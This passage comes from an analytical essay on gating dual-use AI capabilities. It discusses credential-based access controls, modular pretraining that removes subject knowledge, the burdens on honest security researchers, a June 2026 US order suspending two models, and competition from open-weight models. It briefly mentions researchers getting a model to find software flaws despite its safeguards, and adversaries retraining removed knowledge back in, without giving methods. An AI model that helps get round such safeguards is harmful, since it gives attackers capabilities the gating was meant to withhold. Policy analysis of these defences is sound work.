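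Auditors might ask the applicant a few months later which flaws he reported to the software's developers, but by then he may no longer need the account. The identity check becomes useful if the hospital discovers the break-in and investigators connect it to the model, because the company can give them his real name. Whether he fears being identified depends on where he lives.

### Matching credentials to topics

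Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes combining several of these checks in one system. Experts would first sort sensitive knowledge into categories by topic and risk. The company would then decide what proof of identity or qualification a user needs for each category. In the paper's biology example, anyone could get basic knowledge, gene-editing protocols would require an ID check, and answers about viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate.

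The system would classify each answer the model produced and check whether the user had the credential required for that category. If not, it could refuse and tell the user which check would unlock the answer. In doubtful cases, it could release the answer and keep fuller records, or send the answer for review before releasing it. It would refuse unverified users' grey-zone questions by default. An attacker who splits a forbidden project into ordinary-looking questions would therefore need credentials as well as clever wording.

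Wybitul argues that verification can't leave honest users worse off if the company asks for it only where it would otherwise have refused, because they can still accept the refusal or complete the check and get an answer. That is right about honest users, but safety could still suffer because an attacker with genuine credentials would also get answers that the model used to refuse. The paper relies on requirements strict enough to deter nearly all attackers, but it doesn't test whether such requirements exist.

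To estimate the inconvenience, Wybitul searched the topics of a million anonymised Claude conversations for words such as "virus" and "genome". Only 0.85% matched, so even a crude system that required verification for every match would affect few requests. For comparison, one set of existing filters wrongly refused about 0.5% of queries. But the matching requests could come from a small group of users. If 1% of users sent all of them and everyone used the model equally, those users would need verification for 85% of their requests.

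Wybitul acknowledges several other problems. Some dangerous knowledge may consist of pieces that honest researchers need. Classifiers will sometimes misclassify harmless answers. Linking real names to requests creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, and some countries may not offer the certificates the system requires. Wybitul suggests privacy-preserving logs and temporary manual approval for people who can't get a certificate. Neither remedy addresses the more basic weakness that credentials show an applicant's standing but not their purpose.

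Later work has tested one technical part of the idea, putting each sensitive subject in a removable section of the model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small modules to a neural network and trained each mainly on material from one subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Removing a module takes away most of what the model learned from that material, while the rest of the model works nearly as well as before.

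In a test on children's stories, the model did about as well on one removed topic as an ordinary model given 61% of the training. A separate model never trained on the topic scored 65% on the same measure, so removal worked about as well as leaving the material out. A small amount of retraining didn't easily restore the knowledge, though according to the paper, an adversary with more data could probably recover some of it. The largest models tested had 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns), far fewer than leading models are thought to have. The method would let a company switch off virology knowledge for most accounts, but the company would still have to decide which accounts should have it.

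### What honest applicants pay

Delay is one burden on honest security workers. Anthropic's Red Team reviews are overrunning their two-week target, though applicants get any lower tier they qualify for while they wait. Applicants can't correct a form after sending it, so a small mistake may delay them by another seven days.

Refusals can also come without reasons. OpenAI tells applicants that its support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. Withholding those details makes it harder for attackers to learn what to change, but an honest person can't tell whether the problem was a blurred photo, their country or something in their record.

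Several users reported on OpenAI's forum in August 2026 that they had lost Trusted Access for Cyber or failed its verification. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user lost access after more than a month because of a fault at OpenAI, reapplied as instructed, and then learned the account was ineligible. Support staff said they couldn't restore the earlier approval. Another user, in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, lost access a day after the welcome email. A third, in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, completed the identity check with a new account and got the same unexplained message.

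People with problems are the ones who post on such forums, so these accounts don't show how common the problems are. OpenAI may also have had good reasons for some of the refusals. But if nobody can explain or review a decision, the company is unlikely to discover its mistakes. It could let a second reviewer look at new evidence without revealing which check the applicant had failed.

Anthropic limits individuals to its lowest tier, however experienced they are. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, so some researchers can't apply at all, however good their evidence. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what excluded people can do about it. Anthropic publishes detailed criteria for its cyber programme, but neither company describes an independent appeal.

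Stronger account security can also lock out honest users. An individual in OpenAI's programme who loses every security key and recovery key may lose the account permanently, and even somebody with a recovery key must wait 48 hours. These rules keep thieves out because support staff can't make exceptions.

Everyone a company monitors loses some privacy. Anthropic wrote in June that requiring 30-day retention "carries real costs for us with customers", and it later consulted more than 100 of them about an alternative. Individuals have less bargaining power. An independent researcher may have to give a passport and a face scan to one company and unpublished work to another, and a breach at either could expose what the researcher submitted.

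### When the US government barred foreign nationals

The order of June 2026 showed what can happen when a rule depends on something a company hasn't checked, in this case nationality. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

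Anthropic couldn't check nationality in time, so it disabled both models for everyone, Americans included, three days after releasing them.

Nationality should be much easier to verify than purpose, because governments record it and passports show it. But most people don't need a passport to open an account, and the driving licence that Anthropic accepts in its cyber programme usually doesn't show citizenship. A business customer may also have thousands of staff whom Anthropic has never identified. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Wybitul quotes about $2 for an ID check, so verifying 100 million of them would cost about $200 million, and it couldn't be done overnight.

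Access returned first for a small group of US organisations, which the government approved for Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed the change. In its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

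A trusted-access programme is better placed than a public product because it can collect evidence from each applicant before granting access. But it would face the same problem if a new rule depended on a fact it had never asked for. A nationality rule would also have been a poor substitute for a purpose check, since it would have excluded a French hospital's security team and admitted the BlackCat attackers.

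### If attackers can download a similar model

None of these checks covers open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download. If such a model soon matches the restricted ones, attackers can use it while honest people are still applying for access to the restricted ones.

The June dispute gave this objection some support. The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has released earlier Kimi models for download. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor. The flaws were also simple, so the result doesn't show that Kimi could match Fable's model on harder work.

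RUSI judged in June that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed sharply and that some open models were approaching the leaders in cyber tests, though closed models were still better at the deepest reasoning about exploits. It also warned that restrictions may push other countries towards open models, many of them Chinese. A gate that turns away too many honest users could therefore increase demand for models without one.

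Delaying access to a capability can be valuable even if the capability eventually spreads. In a supervised test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 41 hours in all to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and build a working attack on the official release. OpenAI then had the model write patches and reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers. If an open model can do the same work six months later, those particular flaws will already be fixed wherever people have installed the updates.

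If defenders with early access fix 15% of the remaining serious flaws each month, an attacker who gets an equally capable open model after two months will find 72% of the flaws left, and one who gets it after six months will find 38%. Every month a genuine defender waits for approval leaves less time to fix flaws before attackers have such a model. The benefit also depends on new flaws appearing more slowly than defenders fix the old ones.

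Delay may help less in biology, because the human body can't be patched like software. The time is still useful if governments use it to prepare vaccines or extend DNA screening. A downloaded model can't supply DNA, so with wider screening an attacker would also have to get past a supplier that could refuse the order.
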